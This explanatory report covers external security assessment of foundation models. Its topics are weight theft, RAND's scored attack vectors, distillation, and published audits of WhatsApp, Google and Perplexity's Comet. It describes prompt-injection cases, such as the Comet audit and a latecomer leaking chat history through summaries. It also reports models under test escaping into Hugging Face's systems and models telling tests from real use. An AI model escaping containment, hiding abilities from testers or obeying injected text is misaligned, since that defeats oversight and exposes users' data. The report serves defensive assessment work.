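# External security assessment of foundation models and the protection of model weights

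## What is assessed, by whom, and why the weights matter

A foundation model is a large AI model that a company (the developer) trains on broad data and that people use for many tasks, from writing software to summarising legal documents. In an external security assessment, an organisation other than the developer tests the model and the systems around it. Companies have long hired outsiders to look for weaknesses in their computer systems, and much of the work on AI follows that tradition. In newer work, assessors test whether people can talk a model into misbehaving, how much the model could contribute to a cyberattack, and whether an intruder could copy the files that contain it.

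### From training data to a working product

A foundation model is a neural network, made up of layers of simple processing units joined by connections of varying strength. The model's weights are the numbers that record those strengths, and they are learned during training rather than set by hand. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the work of more than 100 independent experts, explains that during pre-training the network processes billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound, and an algorithm adjusts the weights when the network makes mistakes. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Post-training refines the result with smaller, chosen datasets and with feedback that rewards good outputs. Developers usually teach a model to refuse harmful requests at this stage, so its abilities and its refusals are both stored as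 weights in the same very large set of files.

To offer the model as a service, the developer loads copies of the weights onto servers and gives customers access through an application programming interface (API), which lets other software send requests and receive answers. The customers never receive the weights. Most products also add other software around the model. For example, GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat window, content processing and web access. Developers can also turn a model into an agent by connecting it to tools such as a browser or a memory store and letting it pursue a goal over many steps with little supervision.

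An assessor has to know which of these layers is being tested. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) points out that one model can underpin many systems with different risk profiles. A filter that works well in a chat product has no effect when a customer reaches the same model by a route that lacks it.

### Three questions

Discussions of "AI security" often run together three questions that need different tests and different remedies.

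*Can someone attack or misuse the model?* The assessor acts as a hostile user, or plants hostile text in something the model will read, to test whether the safeguards work. Safeguards are measures, such as refusal training and filters, meant to stop people from misusing a deployed model. If they fail, they need to be improved.

*What attacks could the model carry out?* A model that refuses every harmful request may still be able to break into a company's network, so assessors often switch off the safeguards to find out. Such tests carry risks. In July 2026, OpenAI models under test got out onto the internet and into the production systems of Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models and datasets. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) and Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) together describe the incident.

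*Can someone break into the systems that hold the weights?* This question is the closest of the three to ordinary computer security and has little to do with the model's behaviour. It covers who can log in, where the copies are, and whether anyone would notice a large transfer of data. The Safety Report found no confirmed public case of weight theft as of December 2025. In October 2026, Fireworks AI, a company that runs models for more than 10,000 customers, suffered two breaches. Intruders first used the company's internal credentials, and later came in through an outside cloud provider that hosted some of its machines. According to Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026), the investigation found that the earlier breach affected "secrets, datasets and incomplete models" for a limited set of accounts. 杨 (2026), in *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报*,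 lists unfinished model weights among the data that the intruders reached, and Greig (2026), in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*, reports that investigators blamed a financially motivated criminal group for the first intrusion. A breach of a few customers' unfinished weights is far less serious than the theft of a leading developer's main model, but it shows that weights are also held by hosting companies and their suppliers.

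*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) similarly treats misuse of AI systems and information security, including model theft, as separate categories of risk. The answers do affect each other, though. Strong safeguards may make it reasonable to offer a very capable model to the public, but only while the model runs on servers that the developer controls. If someone steals the weights, the safeguards do little to limit use of the model's full capabilities.

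### Why the weights are a special asset

The most influential work on the subject is by RAND (2024), a US research organisation, which catalogued the ways an attacker might reach a model's weights and set out five levels of defence against them. RAND singles out the weights for economic reasons. Building a leading model from scratch requires vast amounts of computing power and data, as well as the developer's unpublished improvements in method. RAND cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, and the Safety Report now puts the cost of a leading system in the hundreds of millions. The weights produced by this spending can fit on a handful of disks.

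To use stolen weights, a thief needs only the model's architecture (the structure the weights fit into) and enough computing power to run the model. A skilled person might infer the architecture from the weights themselves. Running a model costs far less than training it, and RAND put the cost at under half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). The theft also leaves the original weights in place, so the victim may not notice it.

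A developer that serves a model through an API can filter what goes in and out, watch for suspicious use and close accounts, but none of these controls apply to a stolen copy of the weights. Refusal training remains in the copy, but it is easy to remove. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) collects experiments that show this. Lermen and colleagues undid the safety training of Meta's Llama 2-Chat 70B with under $200 of computing, and other researchers removed a model's safety training using about a hundred examples. Another team removed the protections from a closed model through its developer's customisation service, though in that case the developer can withdraw the service or fix the fault.

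A company can change leaked passwords, but a developer cannot disable stolen or leaked weights, which keep working for whoever holds them. RAND counts at least one, and arguably two, of the most capable models of their time as having leaked irreversibly by early 2024. The cases it cites, which involve Meta and the French developer Mistral, were not break-ins.

Weights are also easier to defend than a developer's other secrets, which is a practical reason to concentrate on them. An engineer can memorize the outline of an architecture, and many staff need to know it. Much training data comes from public sources. The weights of a leading model run to terabytes, which makes copying them slower and easier to notice, and most people who work with a model never need to read the full set. But a commercial model has to be available online at all hours, so its developer cannot keep the weights offline.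 RAND also states that keeping weights secret is only part of protecting a model, because an intruder might tamper with the model or disable it without copying anything.

### When anyone can download the weights

Some developers publish their models' weights, including Meta, with its Llama models, and the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Alibaba. OpenAI published the weights of two models in August 2025 but keeps its strongest ones closed. Open weights let researchers study a model in depth, let smaller organisations adapt it to their own language or trade, and let users keep sensitive data on their own machines.

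Theft is not a concern for such a model because, as RAND notes, there is no value in securing particular copies of something that anyone can download. Assessing misuse changes too, because an assessor can no longer take the safeguards as given. The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* reports that a few dozen examples and some minutes of work are enough to defeat even training methods designed to resist tampering. In research by the Institute with the non-profit EleutherAI and the University of Oxford, keeping harmful material out of the training data resisted malicious retraining more than ten times as effectively as defences that developers add afterwards.

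The developer therefore most needs to know what the most malicious users could do with the model, and it must find out before release because it cannot take the release back. This requires testing modified versions of the model as well as the published one. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls for assessors to retrain an open-weight model as a malicious user would, then measure the harm it could do. OpenAI did a version of this with its 2025 open models and reported that the retrained versions stayed below its thresholds for high capability.

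Open models also limit what secrecy can achieve. The Safety Report estimated that the best open models trailed the best closed ones by less than a year, and the Singapore Consensus puts the gap at several months. If that holds, guarding a closed model's weights mostly delays wide access to its capabilities by some months, which gives defenders time to prepare. That delay could matter a great deal for a model that is very good at finding software flaws.

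### What each kind of test can show

*Security assessment*, the broadest term, covers any structured examination that considers how someone could attack a model or its systems and produces findings and advice. Brundage and colleagues divide the activity into verification, which confirms whether a specific claim is true, and evaluation, which measures or characterises something. For example, an assessor might verify a company's claim that it keeps its weights encrypted, or evaluate how often a filter lets harmful requests through.

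A *penetration test* is an authorised attempt to break into a defined set of systems within a fixed time. The usual US guidance, from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), treats security testing as a sequence of planning, execution, analysis and advice on repairs. A successful penetration test proves that a way in exists, but an unsuccessful one proves little, because real attackers have more time and are not bound by the agreed scope. The method also fits AI poorly, which *Rethinking Penetration Testing for AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) attributes to how success is defined. Testers traditionally succeed when they gain control of a computer, an account or some data. If a hostile message causes a bank's AI agent to approve a payment it should have refused, the attacker has succeeded without taking over any machine, and a conventional test might record no breach.

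*Red teaming* covers that gap. It is authorised testing in which people or programs act as attackers. The target can be anything from a chatbot's refusals to a whole company. Assessors commonly report an attack success rate, the share of attempts that worked. They learn little from a single attempt, because a model can give different answers to the same input. Yet *AVISE* (2026) cites the finding that most testing frameworks for language models treat each run as an isolated event. Results also go out of date, and *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026) recommends repeating the exercise in cycles, especially after structural changes to the system. Red teamers can show that a weakness exists, but even repeated tests cannot show that none is left.

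A *capability evaluation* measures what a model can do, here mainly in cyberattack and defence. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) recommends starting with a benchmark, a fixed set of questions with known answers, and bringing in experts for interactive testing if the score is worrying. Benchmarks are quick and cheap, while expert testing costs more but is more accurate. Success on a task shows that the model can do it under those conditions, but failure may mean either that the model lacks the skill or that the testers gave it poor tools or too little time. The Safety Report adds that models have become more likely to distinguish tests from real use, which could hide dangerous abilities from testers.

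An *audit* is a systematic, evidence-based check of an organisation's claims and practices against a standard. It can reveal things that testing a model cannot, such as whether staff follow the access rules or who can overrule the security team. Brundage and colleagues warn of "abstraction errors", in which an assessor tests one component in isolation and draws a conclusion about the whole company. But an audit is reliable only if the standard is sound and the company provides good evidence, and even an accurate finding can become misleading within days or weeks as systems change. The standards are also new, and *AI Security Priorities* (2026) describes the methods for testing compliance with them as underdeveloped.

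### Who does the work

Developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta do most of the testing themselves. They know their systems best and have the fullest access, but they have a commercial interest in releasing on time, which is the main argument for bringing in outsiders.

Among the specialist firms, Irregular (called Pattern Labs until September 2025) concentrates on the most advanced models. Irregular says in *Introducing Frontier AI Security* that it tests both how these models could be misused in cyber operations and how well they withstand attack, and one of its founders co-wrote the RAND study. Trail of Bits, a US firm, and NCC Group, a British one, come from the older business of software review and penetration testing and now apply those skills to AI systems as well.

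Two government bodies appear most often. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI, called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025) assessed 30 models between 2023 and 2025, according to Hurel and colleagues. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, tests models before release under voluntary agreements with developers. Since 2025 its remit has centred on national security, including risks from rival countries' AI systems.

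METR is a non-profit that evaluates how far AI systems can carry out substantial tasks on their own. Cybersecurity is only one part of that work.

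## Where a foundation model can be attacked

A system's attack surface is all the points at which an attacker could reach it. For a foundation model, this includes the chat interface, the separate sets of machines on which the developer trains the model, experiments with it and serves customers, and the staff and other companies' products that the developer depends on. Assessors need a map of the attack surface before they can decide what to test, and the published maps differ considerably in what they include.

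### From training to use

A foundation model can be attacked before it is trained, through data and software that the developer did not make. *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a NIST taxonomy (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), notes that developers often gather training data from various internet sources, which attackers can target. Tampering with training data to change how a model behaves is called data poisoning. Developers also import software, and RAND cites an industry finding that 48 percent of open-source codebases contain at least one known high-risk flaw. In December 2022, attackers got a malicious package into a preview version of PyTorch, a widely used toolkit for building neural networks, and the package stole sensitive data from the machines that installed it.

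Once training is under way, the weights exist in more than one place. The training run saves snapshots of them, called checkpoints, and researchers make copies to experiment on. RAND treats the research environment as separate from training, the company's internal use of the model and the public service. A researcher may make a copy for an afternoon's work and forget to delete it. The security team may then guard the main copy closely without knowing that others exist.

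Once a model is in service, its weights are held in the memory of many specialised chips, and flaws in the chips or their software can expose them. In January 2024, researchers disclosed LeftoverLocals, a flaw that could let a malicious program read private data, potentially including weights, from a graphics chip's memory. Some customers run a model on their own premises, where the safety of the weights depends on someone else's security team rather than the developer's.

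The public interface is the part of the attack surface that the developer exposes on purpose. An attacker with an ordinary account can try to make the model comply with requests it would normally refuse, extract confidential information or copy the model's behaviour. Connecting the model to tools adds to the risk, because its output can then trigger actions. In an early case in January 2023, a user of MathGPT, an application that used OpenAI's GPT-3 to turn questions into computer code, induced the model to write code that gave access to the application's private settings. Attackers can also plant hostile instructions in web pages or email that an agent reads, so they may not need an account.

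Attackers can exploit staff, buildings, hardware and outside vendors at every one of these stages. Engineers and administrators hold the credentials that give access to everything else. RAND was particularly concerned about "break glass" access, which lets a few people in operations or the legal department reach sensitive material in an emergency. Such access bypasses many of the usual defences, and some of the people who hold it know little about technology. Besides the servers, buildings contain printers, laptops and ventilation equipment that may connect to the network. Vendors range from cloud providers with copies of the data to contractors who clean the offices.

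### RAND's 38 routes to the weights

RAND's 2024 study covers one part of this surface, the theft of model weights, in detail. RAND interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies, and listed 38 attack vectors (distinct ways of attacking a system) that could help someone steal weights. It included a vector if it found evidence of real use, if most of the experts who commented on the vector thought it new but likely, or if several of them told RAND of real cases that had stayed secret. RAND then estimated how well each of five classes of attacker could use each vector, from amateurs (OC1) to the top-priority operations of leading states (OC5).

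The scores run from 1 (up to a 20 percent chance of success) to 5 (above 80 percent) in steps of 20 percentage points. They apply to a single operation against an average technology company with only commonplace security. An operation counts as a success if it brings the attacker closer to the weights, even if further steps remain. A single operation against a well-defended developer should therefore be less likely to succeed than the scores suggest, while a developer that many groups attack will face a higher chance that at least one of them succeeds.

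The first four of RAND's nine categories are ordinary kinds of computer intrusion. *Running unauthorised code* means running one's own program on the victim's machines, usually by exploiting a software flaw. The breach of the password manager LastPass began this way, through a flaw in a media program on an employee's home computer that the maker had fixed more than two years earlier. Amateurs have a fair chance of exploiting old flaws like that one, but little chance of exploiting zero-days, which are flaws the software's maker does not yet know about. Only states are likely to have many zero-days.

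*Compromising existing credentials* means using a password or key that belongs to a real user. Lapsus$, a loose group that included teenagers, reached sensitive information at Microsoft, Nvidia, Samsung and other companies, partly by deceiving people. Weak attackers are more likely to succeed in this category than in any other. RAND estimates that even amateurs have a 40 to 60 percent chance of success with either social engineering (tricking staff into helping) or credentials left exposed.

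An attacker can also target the mechanism that decides who gets in, which RAND calls *undermining the access control system itself*. In 2011 intruders broke into DigiNotar, a company that issued the certificates with which websites prove their identity, and produced false ones that exposed the Google accounts of hundreds of thousands of Iranian users. RAND gives criminal groups some chance of succeeding this way and gives states a better one, though it gives even leading states a low chance of planting deliberate weaknesses in widely used products. *Bypassing the primary security system altogether* is much easier, since it relies on mistakes such as a wrong setting or a forgotten copy of the weights. In 2023 Microsoft's AI researchers accidentally exposed 38 terabytes of confidential data, including passwords and keys, because an access token gave access to more than they intended. Amateurs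 have some chance of exploiting such mistakes, and RAND puts a state's chance of finding and using a poorly guarded extra copy above 80 percent.

The fifth category, *AI-specific attack vectors*, exists because AI software is new and developers build it in a hurry. Attackers have exploited flaws in Ray, a framework that many leading AI companies use, to compromise models, access sensitive data and steal computing power. RAND thought criminal groups and insiders were likely to succeed at exploiting flaws in AI software, tampering at AI suppliers and using prompts to make a model run code, but unlikely to succeed at copying a model by querying it.

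*Nontrivial access to data or networks* covers channels the owner does not expect anyone to use, such as eavesdropping, signals that leak from equipment, and ways into "air-gapped" networks, which have no internet connection. The security company ESET identified 17 families of malware that attackers had used against air-gapped networks over 15 years, and suspected that states were behind all of them. RAND also considers states the main attackers in this category. Isolation is also imperfect. One expert told RAND that unintended communication happens about 300 times a year on the classified networks whose operators test for leaks.

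*Unauthorised physical access to systems* ranges from planting a USB stick to a military takeover. At Sumitomo Mitsui Bank in London, attackers posing as overnight cleaners installed devices that recorded what staff typed, to try to steal hundreds of millions of pounds. Criminal groups are likely to succeed with planted devices, but only states could realistically carry out an armed break-in. RAND gives a military takeover at most a 40 percent chance, even for the most capable attackers on its scale, partly because it would provoke retaliation.

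In a *supply chain attack*, the intruder reaches the victim through another company. Attackers broke into the heating and ventilation contractor of the US retailer Target, then stole the financial details of 110 million Target customers. RAND thinks criminal groups are likely to succeed through equipment, services or outside code, and somewhat less likely through a vendor that holds the developer's information.

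The last category, *human intelligence*, means working through people by bribing them, threatening them or placing a recruit inside the company. A software engineer at Motorola received a four-year prison sentence for stealing the company's trade secrets before boarding a plane to China. RAND gives organised criminals and insiders a 60 to 80 percent chance of succeeding through bribery or extortion, and lone professionals at most 20 percent. Only a state can place a trained candidate inside the company. RAND notes that recruiters can lie about who they are and what they want, so an employee who would never knowingly help a foreign government may do so while believing they are serving another cause.

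The table gives RAND's scores for all 38 vectors.

| Category | Attack vector | OC1: amateur | OC2: lone professional | OC3: crime group or insider | OC4: standard state operation | OC5: top-priority state operation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code | Known flaw, fix available | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| | Known flaw, no complete fix | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| | Individual zero-days | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
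| | Zero-days at scale | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| Compromising credentials | Social engineering | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| | Guessing or cracking passwords | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| | Exposed credentials | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| | Expanding access already gained | 2 | 3 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Undermining access control | Weak encryption or authentication | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| | Deliberate backdoors | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
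| | Flaws in the access control code | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| | Secrets that undermine a protocol | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Bypassing the security system | Wrong settings or unapplied policy | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| | Less secure extra copies | 2 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| | Less secure alternative logins | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| AI-specific | Existing flaws in AI software and hardware | 1 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| | Tampering with the AI supply chain | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
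| | Prompts that trigger code | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| | Working out weights from answers (extraction) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| | Training a copy on outputs (distillation) | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Nontrivial access | Air-gapped networks | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| | Signals that leak from equipment | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| | Eavesdropping and wiretaps | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| Physical access | Direct access to sensitive systems | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
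| | Planted portable devices | 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| | Devices in other places | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| | Evading locks, cameras and alarms | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| | Defeating hardware protection | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| | Break-in by armed intruders | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| | Takeover by soldiers | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Supply chain | Services and equipment | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| | Outside code and infrastructure | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
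| | Vendors that hold the developer's data | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Human intelligence | Bribery or persuasion | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| | Extortion of staff | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| | Placing a candidate | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| | Leverage over the organisation | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| | Access that leaders approve | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 |

Amateurs score above the minimum on ten of the 38 vectors, and top-priority state operations get the maximum on 20. On nine vectors, every attacker short of a state gets the lowest score (RAND's own text counts eight). A developer that only wants to keep out criminals can therefore skip some defences, but it cannot concentrate on one category of attack, because defending against one does not protect against the others.

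These scores are less certain than a table suggests. Most of the experts commented on only a minority of the vectors, and RAND describes the scores as a "center of mass" of opinion, not a mathematical average. The experts largely agreed about the four categories of ordinary intrusion, but much less about physical access, suppliers, human intelligence and what states can do in general. On the AI-specific vectors, most agreed only that the uncertainty was large. RAND suspects its estimates are too low, because many of its national security interviewees said the great majority of the advanced state attacks they knew of had never become public.

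RAND also limited the 2024 list to weights. In a follow-up, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) applied the same nine categories to a developer's unpublished techniques and know-how. They identified 44 vectors, six of them new, including former employees, surveillance from outside the building and people who read a screen over someone's shoulder. Stolen weights provide a working model at once, while a stolen technique can improve every later model if the thief has the computing power, data and engineers to use it. Techniques can also leak in conversation, for example at a conference, so an assessor who checks only the routes to the weights could pass a company that is losing its research this way.

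### What the public taxonomies cover

Assessors also draw on three public catalogues of attacks on AI, which have different purposes from RAND's list and from each other.

The NIST taxonomy sorts attacks by the type of AI system, the stage of the life cycle, and the attacker's goals, access and knowledge. For generative AI, Vassilev and colleagues distinguish attacks that make a system unavailable, corrupt its output, extract private information or get round restrictions on its use, and add a class for supply chain attacks. They cover data poisoning and hostile prompts at length, whereas RAND leaves both out except where a prompt leads to code execution. The taxonomy is about attacks that exploit the statistical nature of machine learning, so its index has no class for a bribed employee, a break-in at a data centre or the theft of weights from storage.

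ATLAS, which the US non-profit MITRE maintains, is closer to how security teams work. It extends ATT&CK, MITRE's catalogue of conventional hacking techniques, and lists the techniques that attackers use at each step of an operation against an AI system. CyberDefenders' *MITRE ATLAS* counts about 101 techniques in the May 2026 release, grouped into 16 tactics. Two of those tactics, gaining access to a model and preparing an attack on it, exist only in ATLAS. The catalogue is growing quickly. MITRE's *Secure AI v2 Release* (2026) reports that one project helped add more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques and more than 20 case studies, as part of wider coverage of agents and language models. ATLAS describes what attackers do but doesn't estimate which of them could do it against a given company, so an assessor who needs odds still needs something like RAND's scores. RAND consulted ATLAS but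 did not adopt its structure, because RAND's list of routes to the weights has a different aim.

The third catalogue, a much shorter one, comes from OWASP, a non-profit that publishes guidance on software security. It ranks ten risks for applications built on language models. According to Real Python's *OWASP LLM Top 10*, the 2026 edition starts with prompt injection (hostile text that changes what a model does), sensitive information disclosure, and excessive agency (giving an agent more power than its job requires). The rest are supply chain, data and model poisoning, unbounded consumption, misinformation, hidden context exposure, weaknesses in how applications store and retrieve text, and improper output handling. Security teams use the list as a checklist when planning red teaming.

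Model theft had its own entry, in tenth place, until the 2025 edition, as the comparison of editions in HackerOne's *The OWASP Top 10 for LLMs 2025* shows. The security firm SecureLayer7 explains that "unbounded consumption" now covers model theft along with runaway costs, but someone who reads only the ten headings would not learn that weights need guarding. This is reasonable for OWASP's audience, because most companies that build applications rent access to a model and never hold its weights, but it makes the list a poor guide to assessing a developer.

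### Copying through the public interface

Two of RAND's vectors require no break-in at all, because the attacker works only with the answers that the model gives.

In model extraction, the attacker tries to work out the weights from a large number of the model's answers. Researchers with ordinary customer access have recovered a small part of the weights of several OpenAI models. Experts consulted by RAND disagreed about how hard it would be to recover a whole model, with answers ranging from very easy to obviously infeasible. Vassilev and colleagues cite research that found exact extraction impossible, and found that guaranteeing even an exact imitation of a model's behaviour would take a prohibitive amount of computation.

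Distillation matters more in practice because it does not require an exact copy of the model. Someone collects a stronger model's outputs and trains another model on them. The second model has different weights and behaves somewhat differently, but it may be good enough to compete with the first. Developers routinely distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones, so the dispute is about distilling somebody else's model without permission. Guarding the stored weights does not prevent this, and the original developer may see only what looks like heavy use by paying customers. The developer can limit the number of requests or look for suspicious patterns, but Vassilev and colleagues warn that motivated attackers with enough resources can get round both measures.

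Distillation became a diplomatic matter in 2026. On 8 September three US security agencies accused six Chinese AI companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models, as The Next Web reported in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). Chinese officials had reportedly defended distillation as a standard technique in talks that July, according to Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026). Distillation is indeed common and not in itself illegal, but the terms of OpenAI and Anthropic restrict customers from using it to build competing models. One US official told Reuters that Washington saw distillation as the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. If the agencies are right about the scale, RAND's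 2024 scores for distillation now look low. RAND gave even a leading state's top-priority operation only a 40 to 60 percent chance of success, though it noted that its assessment of this vector could change very rapidly.

The value of distillation depends on what the outputs reveal. Many models now produce a reasoning trace, a record of intermediate steps, before they answer, and developers often keep the full trace from customers because it would help a rival train a model. *Stolen AI Reasoning Could Help China Build Cheaper Rivals* (Townsend, October 2026) reported a flaw in OpenAI's compaction feature, which condenses a long exchange so that a model can carry on working. Researchers at Xint said that the flaw let them move reasoning traces from one model to another, which could make distillation cheaper. The demonstration concerned the traces and did not measure any saving to a rival.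 It shows that a feature with no obvious connection to security can be part of the attack surface.

### Two vendor cases from 2026

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unusual skill at computer security tasks. Because of the risk of misuse, the company offered it only to a limited group of organisations, through a programme called Project Glasswing. Outsiders were reportedly using it on the day of the announcement. VPNCentral's *Unauthorized users reportedly accessed Anthropic’s restricted Mythos cyber model through vendor environment*, which summarises press coverage up to 25 April, describes a small private online group, interested in unreleased models, that gained access through the systems of one of Anthropic's vendors. Anthropic said it was investigating and had seen no evidence of a problem beyond that vendor's environment.

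The coverage mentions no theft of weights. The outsiders used the model where it was running, and reportedly not for cybersecurity work. In late April it was still unclear how long they had had access and whether Anthropic and its vendors had fully cut it off. The harm may have been slight, but Anthropic's main precaution, restricting who could use the model, apparently failed on the first day. RAND's scores, which predate models that are good at finding software flaws, gave amateurs almost no chance of finding a zero-day. An amateur who gained access to such a model, as these outsiders did, might do considerably better.

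The breaches at Fireworks AI, which runs models for other businesses, had wider consequences. Fireworks discovered the first on 6 October 2026. The second began on 23 October at its outside cloud provider. Greig reports that the next day the intruders reached Fireworks' development machines and ran their own program, which exposed more customer data. They gained access to internal company data, invoices, payment histories, datasets and other AI-related data.

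This time the intruders reportedly reached weights, but only those of unfinished models. The incident also affected Fireworks' customers. One of them, the workplace software company Notion, learned of it on 2 November, disconnected its systems from Fireworks and deleted the data it held there. Four days later Fireworks told Notion that the intruders might have reached data belonging to Notion's customers. Notion disabled a feature that relied on Fireworks and stopped using the company to run open-weight models. The incident thus put data at risk for people who had never heard of Fireworks, because it supplied a company they used.

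Fireworks linked the breaches to a wider series of attacks that Google's security researchers call LLMjacking, in which criminals hijack a company's paid access to language models. Greig reports fraudulent charges of more than $100,000 in a single day, and some organisations lost up to $1 million in total before they shut the intruders out. The criminals mainly sought access tokens and other credentials. Some groups specialised in breaking in, then passed the access to others who resold it.

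## How an outside firm carries out an assessment

A security firm usually agrees with the client to examine only part of the attack surface, chosen so that a small team can cover it in weeks or months. The firm then works out who might attack that part, looks for flaws, and reports them privately so that the client can fix them before attackers learn of them. Many of these reports stay private, but a few clients have let firms publish detailed reports about AI systems.

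### Four published assessments

Three of the published assessments concern how to keep messages private when AI processes them on a company's servers. Large models need more computing power than a phone has, so a phone must send messages to those servers if its owner wants AI to summarise them. Meta and Google want to promise users that even company staff cannot read the messages. Both companies use confidential computing, which uses hardware to keep data encrypted or isolated during processing. They combine it with attestation, in which the hardware provides signed evidence of exactly which software it is running.

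Meta hired two firms, Trail of Bits and NCC Group, to examine its system, WhatsApp Private Processing. *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing Security Assessment with Fix Review* (Hess, Hussain and colleagues, 2025) covers Trail of Bits' review of the design, the servers and the code. *Security and Privacy Assessment* (Bakos Lang, Bottinelli and colleagues, 2025) describes NCC Group's examination of the same system, which took more staff time. *Private AI Compute in the Cloud* (Anderson, Bakos Lang and colleagues, 2025) describes another NCC Group team's examination of Google's equivalent.

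The fourth assessment covered an agent. Perplexity, an AI search company, hired Trail of Bits to test Comet, a web browser with a built-in AI assistant, before its launch. Trail of Bits' *Using threat modeling and prompt injection to audit Comet* (2026) describes the results.

| Assessment | Main work | Effort | Findings | Status when published | Left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WhatsApp, Hess and colleagues | February 2025 | 12 engineer-weeks | 28: 8 high, 4 medium, 4 low, 12 informational | 16 resolved, 4 partly resolved, 8 unresolved | Physical attacks, prompt injection, other companies' software |
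| WhatsApp, Bakos Lang and colleagues | First half of 2025 | 115 person-days | 21: 3 medium, 14 low, 4 informational | 16 fixed, 1 not fixed, 4 accepted as risks | Other companies' services, software dependencies |
| Google, Anderson and colleagues | April to September 2025 | 100 person-days | 11: 3 medium, 4 low, 4 informational | All "reported", no retest shown | The platform built on AMD processors, phone apps |
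| Comet, Trail of Bits | April 2025 | Not published | Four prompt injection techniques, no ratings | No list of fixes | Not published |

### Agreeing the scope

The client brings a description of the system, a budget and the questions it wants answered. Hess and colleagues listed ten questions, including whether Meta's engineers could use their privileged access to break the privacy guarantees and whether Meta could send chosen users to particular machines. NCC Group started from seven assurances that Meta wanted to give its users. One was that nobody could target a single person's data without trying to compromise the whole service.

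The two sides then sign a statement of work, which sets out the targets, the time available, the exclusions, and practical rules such as which machines the testers may attack and whom to call if something breaks.

A common weakness at this stage is leaving out something the rest of the system depends on. Google's servers need the isolation that AMD processors provide, but the scope excluded the platform built on those processors. Such exclusions keep the work affordable, but a flaw in the excluded part could undo the protections the firm examined. The system may also change after the two sides agree on the scope. Meta's programmers were still working on Private Processing during both reviews, and Bakos Lang and colleagues warned that the code at launch might differ from the code they had read.

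### Building a threat model

A threat model sets out who would attack the system, what they would want and how they would attack. Hess and colleagues built theirs from Meta's documents and discussions with its staff, during a design review that took two of their 12 engineer-weeks. They divided the system into components and zones of trust, then listed the people who could threaten each one. These included Meta's engineers, employees of the chip makers, ordinary WhatsApp users, and staff at Fastly and Cloudflare, two internet infrastructure companies that run parts of the service.

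The review covered 15 attack scenarios that the system had to withstand and excluded seven others. The covered scenarios included a Meta engineer with lasting physical access to the servers, and an engineer or outside vendor leaking proprietary model weights. The excluded scenarios included collusion between Meta and Fastly, and prompt injection by a WhatsApp user.

Testers use a threat model to decide where to spend their time. For Comet, Trail of Bits defined two zones, the user's computer and Perplexity's servers, and noticed that data moved between them through the assistant's tools, which could fetch web pages, control the browser and search its history. A hostile page that influenced the assistant might therefore reach the user's private accounts, so the firm concentrated on that possibility.

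If the threat model omits an attack, the testers will probably miss it. NCC Group considered prompt injection in WhatsApp and found a weakness that was outside Trail of Bits' scope. People who join a group chat late cannot see the earlier messages, but Bakos Lang and colleagues concluded that a latecomer might plant text that caused another member's AI summary to leak those messages through a link.

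### Getting access and reading the system

The firm now needs documents, source code, accounts and people who can answer questions. Hess and colleagues had full access to the source code and working servers. When the firm is assessing a model rather than the system around it, the level of access also matters, because the firm may see only the model's outputs, some of its internals or the weights themselves. Hurel and colleagues describe a stalemate in which developers restrict access because they fear leaks, which leaves evaluators without the information they need.

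In the Google review, NCC Group had only partial access, so it relied on Google for some of its evidence. When a program crashes, it may save a copy of its memory, which could contain users' data. NCC Group did not have permission to look for such files on Google's machines, so Google's staff crashed three programs during a screen share and showed that no memory file appeared. Anderson and colleagues also checked more than 370 services that Google's programs could contact, but they had little background on most of them, and some links to the services' definitions returned nothing. Where they could not tell how Google applied its access rules, they relied on its explanation.

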